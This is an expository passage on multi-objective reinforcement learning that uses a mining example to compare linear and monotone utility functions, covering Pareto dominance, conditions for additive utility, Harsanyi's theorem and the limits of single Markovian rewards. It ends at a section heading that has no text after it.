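# Linear and monotone utility functions in multi-objective reinforcement learning, and what each assumes about user preferences

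## Reward vectors, policies and utility functions

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to pursue several objectives at once. For example, the operator of a dam wants to generate electricity, supply water for irrigation and prevent floods. Ordinary reinforcement learning combines these objectives into a single number, the reward, and trains the agent to collect as much of it as possible. In the multi-objective version, the agent receives a list of numbers, one per objective, and a separate utility function ranks the results by how good they are for the user.

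Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe how engineers usually arrive at the single number. For the dam, they might set a large penalty for a flood, a bonus for power and a smaller penalty for each step in which farmers go short of water. They train the agent, watch what it does, and adjust these values until the behaviour looks acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this leaves the trade-off to the engineers, who are guessing what the government or the farmers want and how the agent will respond to a new penalty.

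Keeping the objectives apart avoids that guess, but the designer must still decide what to assume about the utility function. According to *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026), researchers typically impose only a mild condition on it, such as linearity or monotonicity. A linear utility function is a weighted sum of the objectives, while monotonicity means only that more of any objective is never worse. The choice between them affects which policies the designer has to compute, whether acting at random can help, and which training methods work.

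### Decisions with a single reward

The standard model of sequential decision-making is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent observes the current state, picks an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to the next state. The probabilities of the possible next states depend only on the current state and action. An MDP also has a probability distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, which shrinks later rewards.

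Röpke (2026), in *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, illustrates this with a traffic light. The state is the number of cars waiting on each approach, the actions are the signal phases, and the reward is minus the total number of waiting cars. Suppose ten cars wait north–south and four east–west, and each green phase clears its whole queue, after which one new car arrives on each approach. If the light always gives green to the longer queue, the total falls from 14 to 6 to 3 and stays there. With γ = 0.9, the discounted sum of rewards is −14 − 0.9 × 6 − 0.81 × 3 − …, or about −43.7. Starting with the shorter queue gives −49.1, so it is the worse first move.

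The return is the discounted sum of rewards from one run. When chance plays a part, the return varies between runs. The value of a policy is its expected return, which is the average over very many runs.

### Decisions with several rewards

A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) differs from an MDP in one respect only: the reward is a vector. Röpke's traffic light becomes an MOMDP once each step yields two numbers, one for delay and one for safety. Return and value become vectors too:

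G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …  (the return vector of one run)

V = E[G]  (the value vector of a policy)

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the reward vectors of successive steps, and E is the expectation over the starting state and everything that happens afterwards. A policy's value vector can differ from the return vector of every one of its runs. For example, a policy that yields (6, 0) in half of its runs and (0, 6) in the other half has the value vector (3, 3).

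The discount factor, γ, already contains a preference. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) give the example of gold nuggets of different sizes at different distances from the start. Whether the agent should collect the small ones nearby or walk to the big ones depends partly on γ, which is chosen by the designer rather than determined by the environment. They therefore suggest treating γ as part of the definition of utility. Most of the literature instead takes a single discount factor for all objectives as given.

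### Kinds of policy

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same situation, whereas a stochastic policy picks at random with set probabilities. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. A history-dependent policy may also use the time, earlier states or the rewards collected so far, and many authors call any such policy non-stationary. A policy can be both stationary and stochastic, for instance if it chooses between two actions by coin toss whenever the agent reaches a certain state.

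With a single reward, these distinctions hardly matter, because every finite discounted MDP has a deterministic stationary policy that is at least as good as any other policy. With several rewards, there may be no such policy. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives an example adapted from White (1982), with one state and three actions that yield (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If γ = 0.9, repeating the first, second or third action for ever gives a value vector of (30, 0), (0, 30) or (10, 10) respectively. Alternating between the first two actions gives about (15.8, 14.2), which is better than (10, 10) on both objectives, and the same is true of alternating for any γ above one half. But the alternating policy is not stationary, because the agent must remember its last action.

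Randomness has a similar effect. A mixture policy draws one of several policies at the start of a run and follows it throughout. If the agent draws between "always the first action" and "always the second" with equal probability, its value vector is (15, 15). A stationary policy that picks either action with equal probability at every step has the same value vector. But every run of the mixture ends at (30, 0) or (0, 30), while a run of the stationary policy usually collects a fair amount of both rewards. The value vector doesn't show this difference, which may or may not matter to the user.

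### Three mining policies

Roijers and colleagues also describe a small mining task, which will serve as the running example. A company can send its equipment to a place that holds only the first mineral, to a place that holds only the second, or to a place that holds both but in smaller amounts. Each step's reward vector records the tonnes of each mineral dug up in that step. The survey gives no quantities, so the ones here are illustrative:

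- Policy A yields (10, 0), ten tonnes of the first mineral and none of the second.
- Policy B yields (0, 10).
- Policy C yields (4, 4).

These are value vectors and involve no discounting. For now, the company must pick one of the three and may not choose among them at random.

Sometimes two vectors are enough to settle a choice. If a fourth site offered (3, 4), nobody who wants both minerals would prefer it to C, which gives more of the first and no less of the second. Economists and engineers call this relation Pareto dominance. One vector dominates another if it is at least as high in every objective and higher in at least one:

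V ≻ V′ if Vᵢ ≥ V′ᵢ for every i, and Vⱼ > V′ⱼ for at least one j.

None of A, B and C dominates another. A has the most of the first mineral and the least of the second, B has the reverse, and C is between them on both. All three therefore lie on the Pareto front, the set of policies whose value vectors no other available policy dominates. Dominance is only a partial ordering, so it leaves some pairs of vectors unranked. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally in *It's a matter of timescale* that the value vectors of several policies alone are not enough to decide which policy to prefer. The company also has to consider what it does with the minerals and what each is worth to it.

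### The utility function

A utility function u, or scalarisation function, makes any two policies comparable by turning a vector of objectives into one number, with higher numbers meaning better results for the user. The function does not have to be written down. Röpke assumes only that a user choosing from a set of options does so in line with some underlying utility function, and Roijers and colleagues allow for one that exists only in the user's mind.

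The designer must choose both a utility function and whether to apply it to the average result, to each run or to each step. Until the section that compares these three options, the function applies to the value vector, so the utility of a policy is u(V).

A linear utility function multiplies each objective by a fixed positive weight and adds up the results:

u(V) = w · V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ.

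By convention the weights are divided by their total so that they sum to 1, which doesn't change the ranking. In the mining task, the natural weights are prices. If a tonne of the first mineral sells for 700 dollars and a tonne of the second for 300, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. In Röpke's traffic example, one setting gives an average delay of ten minutes and a safety score of 9, and the other gives a delay of eight minutes and a score of 7. Delay counts as negative, so weights of 0.3 on delay and 0.7 on safety give 3.3 for the first setting and 2.5 for the second, which favours the safer setting. Swapping the weights gives −4.3 and −3.5, which favours the faster one.

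A monotone utility function need not have any such formula. The condition on it comes in two strengths. Under strict monotonicity, a vector that dominates another always has higher utility:

if V ≻ V′, then u(V) > u(V′).

Under weak monotonicity, a vector that is at least as high in every objective never has lower utility:

if Vᵢ ≥ V′ᵢ for every i, then u(V) ≥ u(V′).

Every strictly monotone function is also weakly monotone, but not the reverse. A function that gives every policy a utility of zero satisfies the weak condition, as Roijers and colleagues point out, and so does one that counts only the smaller of two tonnages. The latter rates (4, 4) and (4, 6) the same, which a strictly monotone function could not do. The meaning of "monotonically increasing" varies between papers. Hayes and colleagues use it for the strict condition, whereas Mannion and Rădulescu (2023), in *Comparing utility-based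 and Pareto-based solution sets in multi-objective normal form games*, give the formula for the weak one. In what follows, "monotone" on its own means weakly monotone. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies the same idea to costs with the signs reversed, so the user is better off when one cost falls and the others stay the same.

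A dominated policy cannot be best for a user with a strictly monotone utility function, because the policy that dominates it has higher utility. If the function is only weakly monotone, a dominated policy can tie for best, but it cannot have higher utility than the policy that dominates it.

The table shows how much the choice of function matters for the mining policies. It gives the values of two weighted sums and the "smaller tonnage" function for the same three vectors.

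| Policy | Value vector | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Weights 0.3 and 0.7 | Smaller tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| B | (0, 10) | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| C | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each column has a different winner. The last function is only weakly monotone. Adding one hundredth of the total tonnage makes it strictly monotone, and the utilities become 0.1, 0.1 and 4.08, so C still wins.

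### A narrow assumption inside a wide one

Linear and monotone utility may sound like rival theories of what users want. In fact every weighted sum with positive weights is strictly monotone. Suppose V dominates V′. The difference in utility is

w · V − w · V′ = w₁(V₁ − V′₁) + … + wₙ(Vₙ − V′ₙ).

Each bracketed difference is zero or positive, at least one is positive, and every weight is positive, so the sum is positive. Some authors, including Röpke, also allow weights of zero. An objective with zero weight can increase without changing utility, so the function is then only weakly monotone.

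A strictly monotone utility function need not be linear. The adjusted "smaller tonnage" function, for example, is strictly monotone but is not a weighted sum. A designer who assumes linearity therefore assumes monotonicity and also that each extra tonne of a given mineral adds the same amount of utility, however much of either mineral the company already has. This extra assumption is useful if it is true of the user, but if it is false, the agent may optimise the wrong thing. Assuming only monotonicity is much safer, and Mannion and Rădulescu call it a "very minimal assumption", but it gives the designer much less information about the user's preferences.

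### Starting from the user or from the Pareto front

In the older approach, which Roijers and colleagues call axiomatic, the designer assumes that the answer to a multi-objective problem is the Pareto front, computes it and lets the user pick a policy. In the utility-based approach, which they and Hayes and colleagues defend, the designer first gathers the available information about the user's utility and about which kinds of policy are acceptable, then works out which policies to look for. For a single user with a monotone utility function, the axiomatic approach loses nothing in principle, since, as Mannion and Rădulescu note, the Pareto front always contains a best policy for that user, assuming one exists. The main objection is practical. Hayes and colleagues argue that the front is typically too large and can take a prohibitive amount of computation, and that much of this effort may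 go into policies of little use to the user. In the mining task, an axiomatic designer would hand over A, B and C, while a utility-based designer would first find out how the company earns its money.

Rodriguez-Soto reports that most methods are now utility-based, though authors still usually define the Pareto front without mentioning utility. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the older framing. It gives discovering the Pareto front as the general goal of the field, and then works with weighted sums.

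## Deciding whether a weighted sum fits the user's preferences

Suppose the mining company adopts a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.6 per tonne of the first mineral and 0.4 per tonne of the second. One tonne of the first is then worth 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 tonnes of the second, however much of either mineral the company has. The company values (0, 10) and (1, 8.5) equally, since both have a utility of 4, and (9, 1.5) and (10, 0) equally, since both have a utility of 6. It would therefore give up at most 1.5 tonnes of the second mineral for another tonne of the first, whether it has none of the first or nine tonnes.

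A utility function with a constant rate cannot represent satiation or thresholds. The hundredth tonne of the first mineral adds 0.6, the same as the first. If the company has promised a customer five tonnes and must pay a penalty for delivering less, the step from 4.9 to 5 tonnes matters far more than the step from 5 to 5.1. A weighted sum gives both steps the same value, 0.06.

A weighted sum also rules out interaction between objectives. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, give the example of shoes: extra left shoes are worth more, up to a point, to someone who has more right shoes. Interaction can also lower value, as when someone with plenty of pears has less use for another apple. If the company makes an alloy from equal parts of its two minerals, the value of an extra tonne of one depends on how much it has of the other, so no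 pair of weights can describe what a tonne is worth to it.

Finally, a company with a linear utility function is risk-neutral. Suppose one policy yields (4, 4) in every run, while another yields (8, 8) in half of its runs and (0, 0) in the rest. Both have an average utility of 4, so the company must be indifferent between them, even if a run without income would leave it unable to pay wages.

### Weights are rates, not degrees of importance

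Roijers et al. and Hayes et al. define a weight as the amount that one unit of an objective contributes to utility, so the weight depends on the unit. If the company starts measuring the second mineral in kilograms, its values become a thousand times larger, and its weight must fall from 0.4 to 0.0004 to keep the ranking the same. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are about 0.9993 and 0.0007. The company's preferences have not changed, although the second mineral might now look negligible.

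How much an objective matters to a decision also depends on how far the available policies differ on it. Suppose the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the company must choose between (10.1, 2) and (10, 12). The first policy gains 0.09 from its extra tenth of a tonne, but the second gains 1 from its ten extra tonnes, so the second has the higher weighted sum. A designer should therefore set the weights by asking the user how much of one objective would make up for losing one unit of another, rather than by asking the user to rate each objective's importance out of ten.

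Weights also do not set the proportions of the result. Hayes and colleagues give the example of an engineer who wants to double a power system's average output. Doubling the reward for power may not achieve this, because the relationship between reward weights and outcomes can itself be non-linear.

### Conditions for adding up separate utilities

Decision theorists have worked out what must be true of a user for utility to be a sum at all. An additive utility function has the form

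u(V) = u₁(V₁) + u₂(V₂) + … + uₙ(Vₙ),

where each uᵢ is a function of one objective only. A weighted sum is the special case in which each uᵢ is a fixed weight times Vᵢ.

The basic condition is preferential independence, a term that Fishburn and Wakker trace to Keeney and Raiffa's work on decision analysis. If two options are equal on some objectives, the user's preference between them must not depend on what those equal levels are. For example, suppose a government judges plans for a dam on power, irrigation and flood protection. If two plans give the same protection, its choice between more power and more irrigation must not depend on whether that protection is good or poor. It would violate the condition if it preferred more irrigation when protection was good but more power when protection was poor, because it then needed the power to run flood pumps. *Multiattribute Utility Functions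 Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015) describes the condition as a requirement that trade-offs among any subset of the objectives not depend on the levels of the rest.

In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu proved that, with three or more objectives, preferential independence needs only three further conditions to guarantee that an additive function represents the user's preferences. The user must be able to rank all options consistently, every objective must affect the ranking, and the ranking must be continuous, so that very small changes in an option don't cause sudden jumps. Fishburn (1970) restates the theorem in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*.

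With two objectives, preferential independence is too weak. It then asks only that the user's ranking of amounts of one mineral should not depend on the amount of the other, which is true of anyone who always wants more of both. Fishburn's version of Debreu's theorem for two objectives therefore uses a stronger condition, which compares three pairs of options. For example, suppose a user is indifferent between (2, 3) and (1, 4), and also between (1, 6) and (4, 3). If utility is additive, then

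u₁(2) + u₂(3) = u₁(1) + u₂(4) and u₁(1) + u₂(6) = u₁(4) + u₂(3).

Adding the two equations and cancelling the common terms gives u₁(2) + u₂(6) = u₁(4) + u₂(4), so the user must also be indifferent between (2, 6) and (4, 4). Suppose a mining company sells to a buyer who pays one unit of money per tonne of either mineral, plus a bonus of 3 for any delivery with at least four tonnes of each. The company's utility is strictly monotone, but it is not additive, because the company has both of the original indifferences and yet earns 8 from (2, 6) and 11 from (4, 4).

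When outcomes are uncertain, an additive utility function requires a further condition, because a user whose preferences over known outcomes are additive may still care how the objectives vary together. Fishburn gives an example with income in two successive years. One gamble offers an even chance of 5,000 dollars in both years or 100,000 dollars in both. The other offers an even chance of 5,000 then 100,000, or 100,000 then 5,000. If a person's utility is additive across years, their expected utility depends only on the probabilities for each year taken separately. These are the same in both gambles, so that person must be indifferent between them. Fishburn suspects that many people would prefer the second gamble, which guarantees one good year.

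This condition, called additive independence, requires two gambles to be equally good if they give the same chances for each objective separately. Fishburn proves that an expected-utility maximiser who can face any combination of levels has an additive function if and only if the condition holds, and that checking it on fifty-fifty gambles is enough. He adds that the condition may be more reasonable when the objectives are very different in kind than when they are, say, income in different years. The mining company can test the condition by asking whether it is indifferent between an even chance of (0, 0) or (10, 10) and an even chance of (10, 0) or (0, 10). An alloy maker would choose the first gamble, and a company worried about its wage bill would choose the second.

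Weaker conditions allow more kinds of function. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (Keeney, 1971) introduced utility independence, under which a user's ranking of gambles on one objective doesn't depend on the fixed levels of the others. The function (1 + V₁)(1 + V₂) meets this condition but isn't additive. It gives an expected utility of 61 to the even chance of (0, 0) or (10, 10), but only 11 to the even chance of (10, 0) or (0, 10). *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* (Fishburn and Keeney, 1975) derives additive, multiplicative and "quasi-additive" forms from such conditions, so a designer who has established only utility independence can't assume a sum.

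An additive utility function need not be linear. The function √V₁ + √V₂ is additive, but the first tonne of a mineral adds 1 to utility while the tenth adds only about 0.16. Additive utility is a weighted sum only if each extra unit of an objective adds the same utility however much the user already has. For a user with additive expected utility, this means being risk-neutral in each objective, so, for example, five tonnes for certain must be exactly as good as an even chance of ten or none.

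Many designers make all these assumptions without noticing. Fishburn's *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965) observes that most procedures for rating people, products and other things by several criteria rely on independence, often implicitly. An engineer who adds up a bonus for power and a penalty for floods relies on it in the same way.

### Harsanyi's argument for linearity

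There is also an argument that a rational user's utility should be linear, based on a theorem about groups of people that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Skalse and Abate (2024) restate the theorem in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. Each person in a group, and the group itself, has a utility function over a finite set of outcomes. Suppose that whenever two lotteries over the outcomes give every person the same expected utility, they also give the group the same expected utility. Then the group's utility function must be a linear combination of the individual ones.

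To apply the theorem to a single user, put objectives in the place of people. The argument then has two premises:

- The user ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- The user is indifferent between any two lotteries with the same average in every objective.

By the second premise, the expected utility of a lottery depends only on its average vector V, so it can be written W(V). Now combine two lotteries, with averages V and V′, by choosing the first with probability p and the second otherwise. The average of the combination is pV + (1 − p)V′. By the first premise, its expected utility is the same mixture of the two expected utilities, so

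W(pV + (1 − p)V′) = pW(V) + (1 − p)W(V′).

Only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property for all lotteries. If the user wants more of every objective, the weights are positive.

Anyone with a non-linear utility function must therefore reject one of the premises. Suppose the company's utility is the smaller of the two tonnages, and it can toss a coin to choose between A, which yields (10, 0), and B, which yields (0, 10). If the company calculates utility for each run, A, B and the coin toss all have a utility of 0, because every run leaves it without one of the minerals. But a policy that yields (5, 5) in every run has a utility of 5, even though it has the same average yield as the coin toss. This company accepts the first premise and rejects the second.

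If it applies the function to its average tonnage instead, A and B still have a utility of 0, but the coin toss has a utility of 5. The company now accepts the second premise and gives up the first. More precisely, it gives up the independence axiom of expected utility theory. In the form that Fishburn and Wakker use, the axiom is that if P and P′ are equally good, then for any lottery Q and any probability λ between 0 and 1,

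λP + (1 − λ)Q is as good as λP′ + (1 − λ)Q.

Let P be A, let P′ and Q both be B, and let λ be one half. The left-hand side is the coin toss between A and B. The right-hand side is a coin toss between B and B, which is just B. So anyone who accepts the axiom and ranks A and B equal must also rank the coin toss between A and B equal to each of them.

One argument that preferring the coin toss is irrational is that the results of a lottery are mutually exclusive. Fishburn and Wakker report that the economist Paul Samuelson hesitated over the axiom until he considered this. Left and right shoes go together only for someone who has both, and a lottery delivers one prize or the other. On this view, the value of one prize can't depend on another that the user would have received instead.

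This argument is good when the company runs its policy once. It is much weaker when the company runs the policy hundreds of times and pools the output, because the results are then no longer mutually exclusive. Half of the runs yield the first mineral and half yield the second, so the company ends up with plenty of both and can sensibly prefer the coin toss to A or B. Harsanyi's argument therefore gives little reason for linearity when the user cares about a long-run average. When the user cares about single runs, the argument depends on whether the averages of the objectives contain everything that matters, which they don't for a company that cannot survive a bad run.

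### Reduction to a single reward

Whatever its merits as a description of users, linear utility makes the designer's problem much easier. Write the utility of a policy as a weighted sum of its value vector, and then move the weights inside:

w · V = w · E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] = E[w · r₀ + γ(w · r₁) + γ²(w · r₂) + …].

With fixed weights, the weighted sum has the same value whether it is taken before or after summing rewards over steps and averaging over runs. The designer can therefore use w · rₜ, a single number, as the reward for each step. As Roijers and colleagues point out, this gives an ordinary MDP, so standard methods apply and some deterministic stationary policy, which needs neither memory nor randomness, is optimal.

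The earlier example with one state and three actions shows the effect. The actions yield (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), and γ is 0.9. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the weighted rewards are 1.8, 1.2 and 1. Repeating the first action forever gives a discounted return of 18, while alternating between the first two gives about 15.2. With equal weights, the weighted rewards are 1.5, 1.5 and 1. The first action, the second action and any mixture or alternation of the two then all give a return of 15, so the agent can repeat either action without lowering its return.

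Applying a non-linear function to each step's rewards and then summing the results can give a different answer from applying it to the total rewards. If the agent alternates between the first two actions, the smaller of its two totals is about 14.2, but the smaller reward in every step is 0. If the designer used the smaller reward as each step's reward, the agent would repeat the third action forever, and its smaller total would be only 10.

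Roijers and colleagues add that a designer who knows the weights may still prefer to keep the objectives separate during learning. In large problems, where the agent has to approximate values, the individual components can be easier to estimate than their weighted sum.

### Which tasks a single reward can express

Linear utility is thus sufficient for reducing the problem to a single reward. Skalse and Abate prove that it is also necessary if that reward must reproduce the user's whole ranking of policies. Their result covers users whose ranking depends only on the expected discounted total of each objective. The designer may replace the reward vector with a single reward that depends only on the current state and action (a Markovian reward), but must keep the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor unchanged. If some such reward ranks all policies as the user does,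 then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards.

The proof starts from the discounted count of how often a policy takes each action in each state, averaged over runs. The policy's value under any reward function R is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the reward times this count, so it is linear in the counts. Suppose that R reproduces the user's ranking. If two policies have the same total for every original objective, the user must rank them equal, so they have the same value under R. The value under R is therefore a linear function of the counts that changes only if the total for some objective changes. By linear algebra, it is a weighted sum of those totals. The hard part is showing that policies produce enough different combinations of counts for this step to work.

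Skalse and Abate describe the result as analogous to Harsanyi's theorem, but it doesn't follow directly from that theorem. Harsanyi's theorem assumes a finite set of outcomes, whereas an MDP can have infinitely many possible runs. It also considers every lottery over the outcomes, while an agent can produce only the lotteries that correspond to a policy.

Several natural goals cannot be expressed by any Markovian reward. One is ranking policies by their lowest total on any objective, unless the same objective is lowest under every policy. Except in trivial cases, the same holds for ranking policies by how many objectives reach a set threshold, and for maximising one objective once another has reached a threshold. A strict order of priority among the objectives cannot be expressed either.

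A designer mostly cares about the best policy, but training in complex environments usually stops short of the optimum, so Skalse and Abate argue that the reward should also rank the imperfect policies correctly. Making one chosen policy optimal is easier. They note that any given deterministic stationary policy is optimal under some Markovian reward. To get policy C, for instance, the company could give the agent a reward of 1 for digging at the site with both minerals and 0 elsewhere. But to choose this reward, the designer must already know that C is the policy to aim for. The reward also ranks C above a policy that splits its time equally between the other two sites, although a company that wants to maximize the smaller of its two average tonnages would prefer that policy's (5, 5) to C's (4, 4).

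They prove a related result for attitudes to risk. Most people would rather have 900,000 dollars for certain than an even chance of two million or nothing, although the gamble is worth a million on average. If γ is at least 0.5, a designer cannot make an agent more cautious in this way by adjusting its Markovian reward without also changing how the reward ranks some runs. When two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same way, the return under one is a positive multiple of the return under the other, plus a constant, so the agent is equally willing to gamble under both. Markovian rewards have this limit because whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already earned, and the current state need not contain that information.

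### Goods with market prices

A weighted sum fits best when the user buys or sells everything at fixed prices. Hayes and colleagues say that utility will typically be linear if all the objectives are quantities of goods traded on an open market. At the earlier prices of 700 and 300 dollars a tonne, policy A earns the most, and the company has no reason to mine a balanced mixture because it can sell the mineral it has and buy the one it lacks.

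The prices don't have to be known in advance. In Roijers and colleagues' version of the mining task, prices change daily, and in another of their examples, a transport authority must buy pollution credits whose price fluctuates. The utility function is linear in both cases, although its weights vary with the prices.

But a market price makes utility linear only if the user sells too little to affect the price. Suppose each mineral starts at 500 dollars a tonne, and its price falls by 25 dollars for every tonne the company sells. Ten tonnes of one mineral then sell for 250 dollars a tonne and bring in 2,500 dollars. Four tonnes of each mineral sell for 400 dollars a tonne and bring in 3,200 dollars in total. C is now the best policy, although the company still cares only about money. Linear utility also requires that the company can sell everything it digs up, has no contracts that require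 a minimum amount, and can absorb a run of poor results.

Objectives that have no market price are harder to weight. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a new train line that would make the transport system more efficient but obstruct a beautiful view. Economists could price the view by measuring how much nearby houses lose in value. Roijers and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle, but object that it forces people to express their preferences in an unnatural way. People often find it easier to choose between actual alternatives than to set hypothetical exchange rates between objectives.

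Designers also use weighted sums where the true relationship is probably not linear. Hayes and colleagues give the example of wind farms, where running the turbines harder produces more electricity but also puts more stress on their components. Operators often combine power and stress in a weighted sum, using their own expertise to set the weights, even though the link between control actions and maintenance costs is expected to be complex. The convenience may justify a small error, but Hayes and colleagues warn that using linear utility for non-linear preferences leads to a suboptimal policy, which here could shorten the turbines' life.

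### A policy that no weights select

In the mining task, the error is easy to see. Let w be the weight on the first mineral and 1 − w the weight on the second. The utilities of the three policies are

A: 10w  B: 10(1 − w)  C: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4.

C beats A only if w is below 0.4 and beats B only if w is above 0.6, so no value of w makes C beat both.

| w | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | B |
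| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | B |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | A and B |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | A |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 4 | A |

Yet nothing dominates C, and a company might well want it. Roijers and colleagues suggest that the owner may have clients with different interests and want to satisfy all of them at least partly. The owner's utility function is then non-linear, even if the owner has never thought about it.

The compromise C is available, but no value of w makes the agent choose it. An engineer who tunes the weights by hand could easily miss this. At w = 0.2, the agent digs up only the second mineral, and doubling w to 0.4 changes nothing. Somewhere past 0.5, the agent switches to digging up only the first. The engineer might conclude that the agent needs finer tuning or more training, or that no compromise is available.

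C, the site with both minerals, never wins because it yields less than an equal mixture of A and B, which averages (5, 5). If C yielded (6, 6), it would win for every w between 0.4 and 0.6. A designer who relies on weights will therefore find some compromises and miss others, depending on how much each one yields.

### Enlarging the reward vector

A defender of weighted sums can reply that the reward vector is simply too short. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which Roijers and colleagues discuss, is that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. If two tonnages are not enough to describe what the company wants, the designer should add more components until utility is linear in them. For instance, the smaller of the two tonnages dug up in each step could become a third component. The policies then yield

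A: (10, 0, 0)  B: (0, 10, 0)  C: (4, 4, 4).

With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, A and B each have a utility of 3 and C has a utility of 4. C now has the highest utility, and the utility function is still a weighted sum.

A method called successor features is a well-developed form of this idea. As Mertens and colleagues explain, the designer assumes that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of features of the situation, and the agent learns how much of each feature a policy will accumulate. The features can be anything, and the agent can even learn them. In the extreme case, each state has its own feature, which equals 1 when the agent is in that state and 0 otherwise. Any reward that depends only on the state is then a weighted sum of the features, with each state's reward as the weight of its feature. Mertens and colleagues accept that non-linear functions of the reward vector would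 then be unnecessary.

The reply has a drawback even where it works. With one feature per state, utility is linear for every possible reward, so linearity is no longer an assumption about the user. The user must also supply a weight for each state, possibly thousands or millions of numbers, instead of comparing two minerals.

More importantly, the reply works only for preferences about single steps. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car that hits things. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, and many gentle bumps don't carry the same risk as one violent crash. The designer can calculate the injury risk of each impact, add it to the vector as a new component and let the agent minimise the total.

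Now suppose that the company operates for two steps and wants the smaller of its two *total* tonnages to be as large as possible. Digging at the mixed site twice yields (8, 8), while visiting each of the other two sites once yields (10, 10), which is better. The added component is 4 per step at the mixed site and 0 per step at the others, so it totals 8 for the worse plan and 0 for the better one. An agent that maximises this component will therefore choose the worse plan.

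Mertens and colleagues point out that once the components have been added up over time, the method allows only linear combinations of the totals. Their example involves workers exposed to toxic substances. The most experienced of three workers receives an average dose of 17.5 units a day on the most dangerous task. A single day's exposure becomes harmful at about 25 units, so this dose is below the daily level, but over a 30-day month it adds up to 525, which is above the monthly level of 400. The features of a single day can't show this unless they include the worker's exposure so far.

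The designer can therefore repair the method by adding the running totals to the state. In the two-step example, let the reward for each step be the increase in the smaller total. Visiting the first mineral's site takes the totals from (0, 0) to (10, 0), for a reward of 0. Visiting the second mineral's site then takes them to (10, 10), for a reward of 10. The rewards sum to 10, the utility the company wanted, while the plan that ends at (8, 8) earns only 8. Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it holds the set of states fixed. They mention a similar case, in which the environment branches like a tree, so that each state can be reached in only one way, and a Markovian reward can reproduce any function of the return. But they object that the designer must know the environment in detail to construct such a reward, and that it wouldn't have the same effect in a different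 environment.

Keeping running totals also makes the problem much larger. The original mining task needs only one state, but after 100 steps with a choice of three sites, there are 5,151 possible pairs of totals. Roijers and colleagues warn that this growth can make the converted problem intractable, which removes the main advantage of a weighted sum.

Even then, the repair works only if the company cares about the totals of each run. If it cares about its average totals over many runs, it may prefer a coin toss between A and B to either policy alone. A reward based on single runs gives the coin toss a value halfway between A and B, so the coin toss can never score above both, however many components or running totals the designer adds.

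## Deciding whether more of every objective is always at least as good

A designer who cannot justify a weighted sum can still assume that the user's utility is monotone. This means that increasing one objective while the others stay fixed never makes the user worse off, whatever the levels of the others. For the mining company, an extra tonne of the second mineral must never reduce utility, whether the company has none of the first mineral or a warehouse full of it.

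A designer can check the assumption by asking whether the user could discard a surplus at no cost, which economists call free disposal. If the company can leave unwanted ore in the ground, extra ore cannot hurt it. But suppose it makes an alloy from equal parts of the two minerals and pays 0.1 per tonne to dispose of any surplus. Its utility is then the smaller tonnage minus a tenth of the surplus, which is 4 for (4, 4) but only 3.8 for (4, 6). The extra tonnage of the second mineral makes the company worse off, so its utility function is not monotone. The designer can restore monotonicity by adding the negative of the surplus to the vector as a third objective.

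### What monotonicity leaves open

Monotonicity sets no limit on exchange rates. A company with a monotone utility function may prefer (0, 10.001) to (9, 10), giving up nine tonnes of the first mineral for one more kilogram of the second. The rate may also change with the amounts, and utility may jump at a threshold. (Some functions with jumps have no best policy, a problem for a later section.)

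Attitudes to risk are open too. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, studied a game in which each player either keeps some coins or puts them into a common pot, which then grows by a set factor and pays out equal shares. Suppose there are two players with four coins each, and the factor is 1.5. If both contribute, each gets 6 coins. If only one contributes, both get 3 from the pot, and the other player also keeps 4. Orzan and colleagues treat the share of the pot, V₁, and the coins kept, V₂, as two objectives, with the utility function

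u(V) = V₁^β + V₂.

A player with an exponent β below 1 avoids risk on the pot, and one with β above 1 seeks it. If β = 1, keeping the coins is always better, giving 7 instead of 6 if the other player contributes and 4 instead of 3 if not. If β = 2, contributing is always better, giving 36 instead of 13 if the other player contributes and 9 instead of 4 if not. The best action is therefore different under the two functions, even though both are strictly monotone. In experiments with learning agents, Orzan and colleagues found that risk-averse utility functions strongly reduced cooperation.

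The difference between strict and weak monotonicity matters most when an agent optimises one particular function. An agent that maximises the smaller tonnage, for instance, may return (4, 4) when (4, 6) was available, unless the designer adds the small bonus for total tonnage described earlier. The difference hardly matters when the function is unknown and the designer only wants a set of policies to choose from, because, as Roijers and colleagues point out, the policies that suffice for every strictly monotone function also suffice for every weakly monotone one.

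### Five families of non-linear utility function

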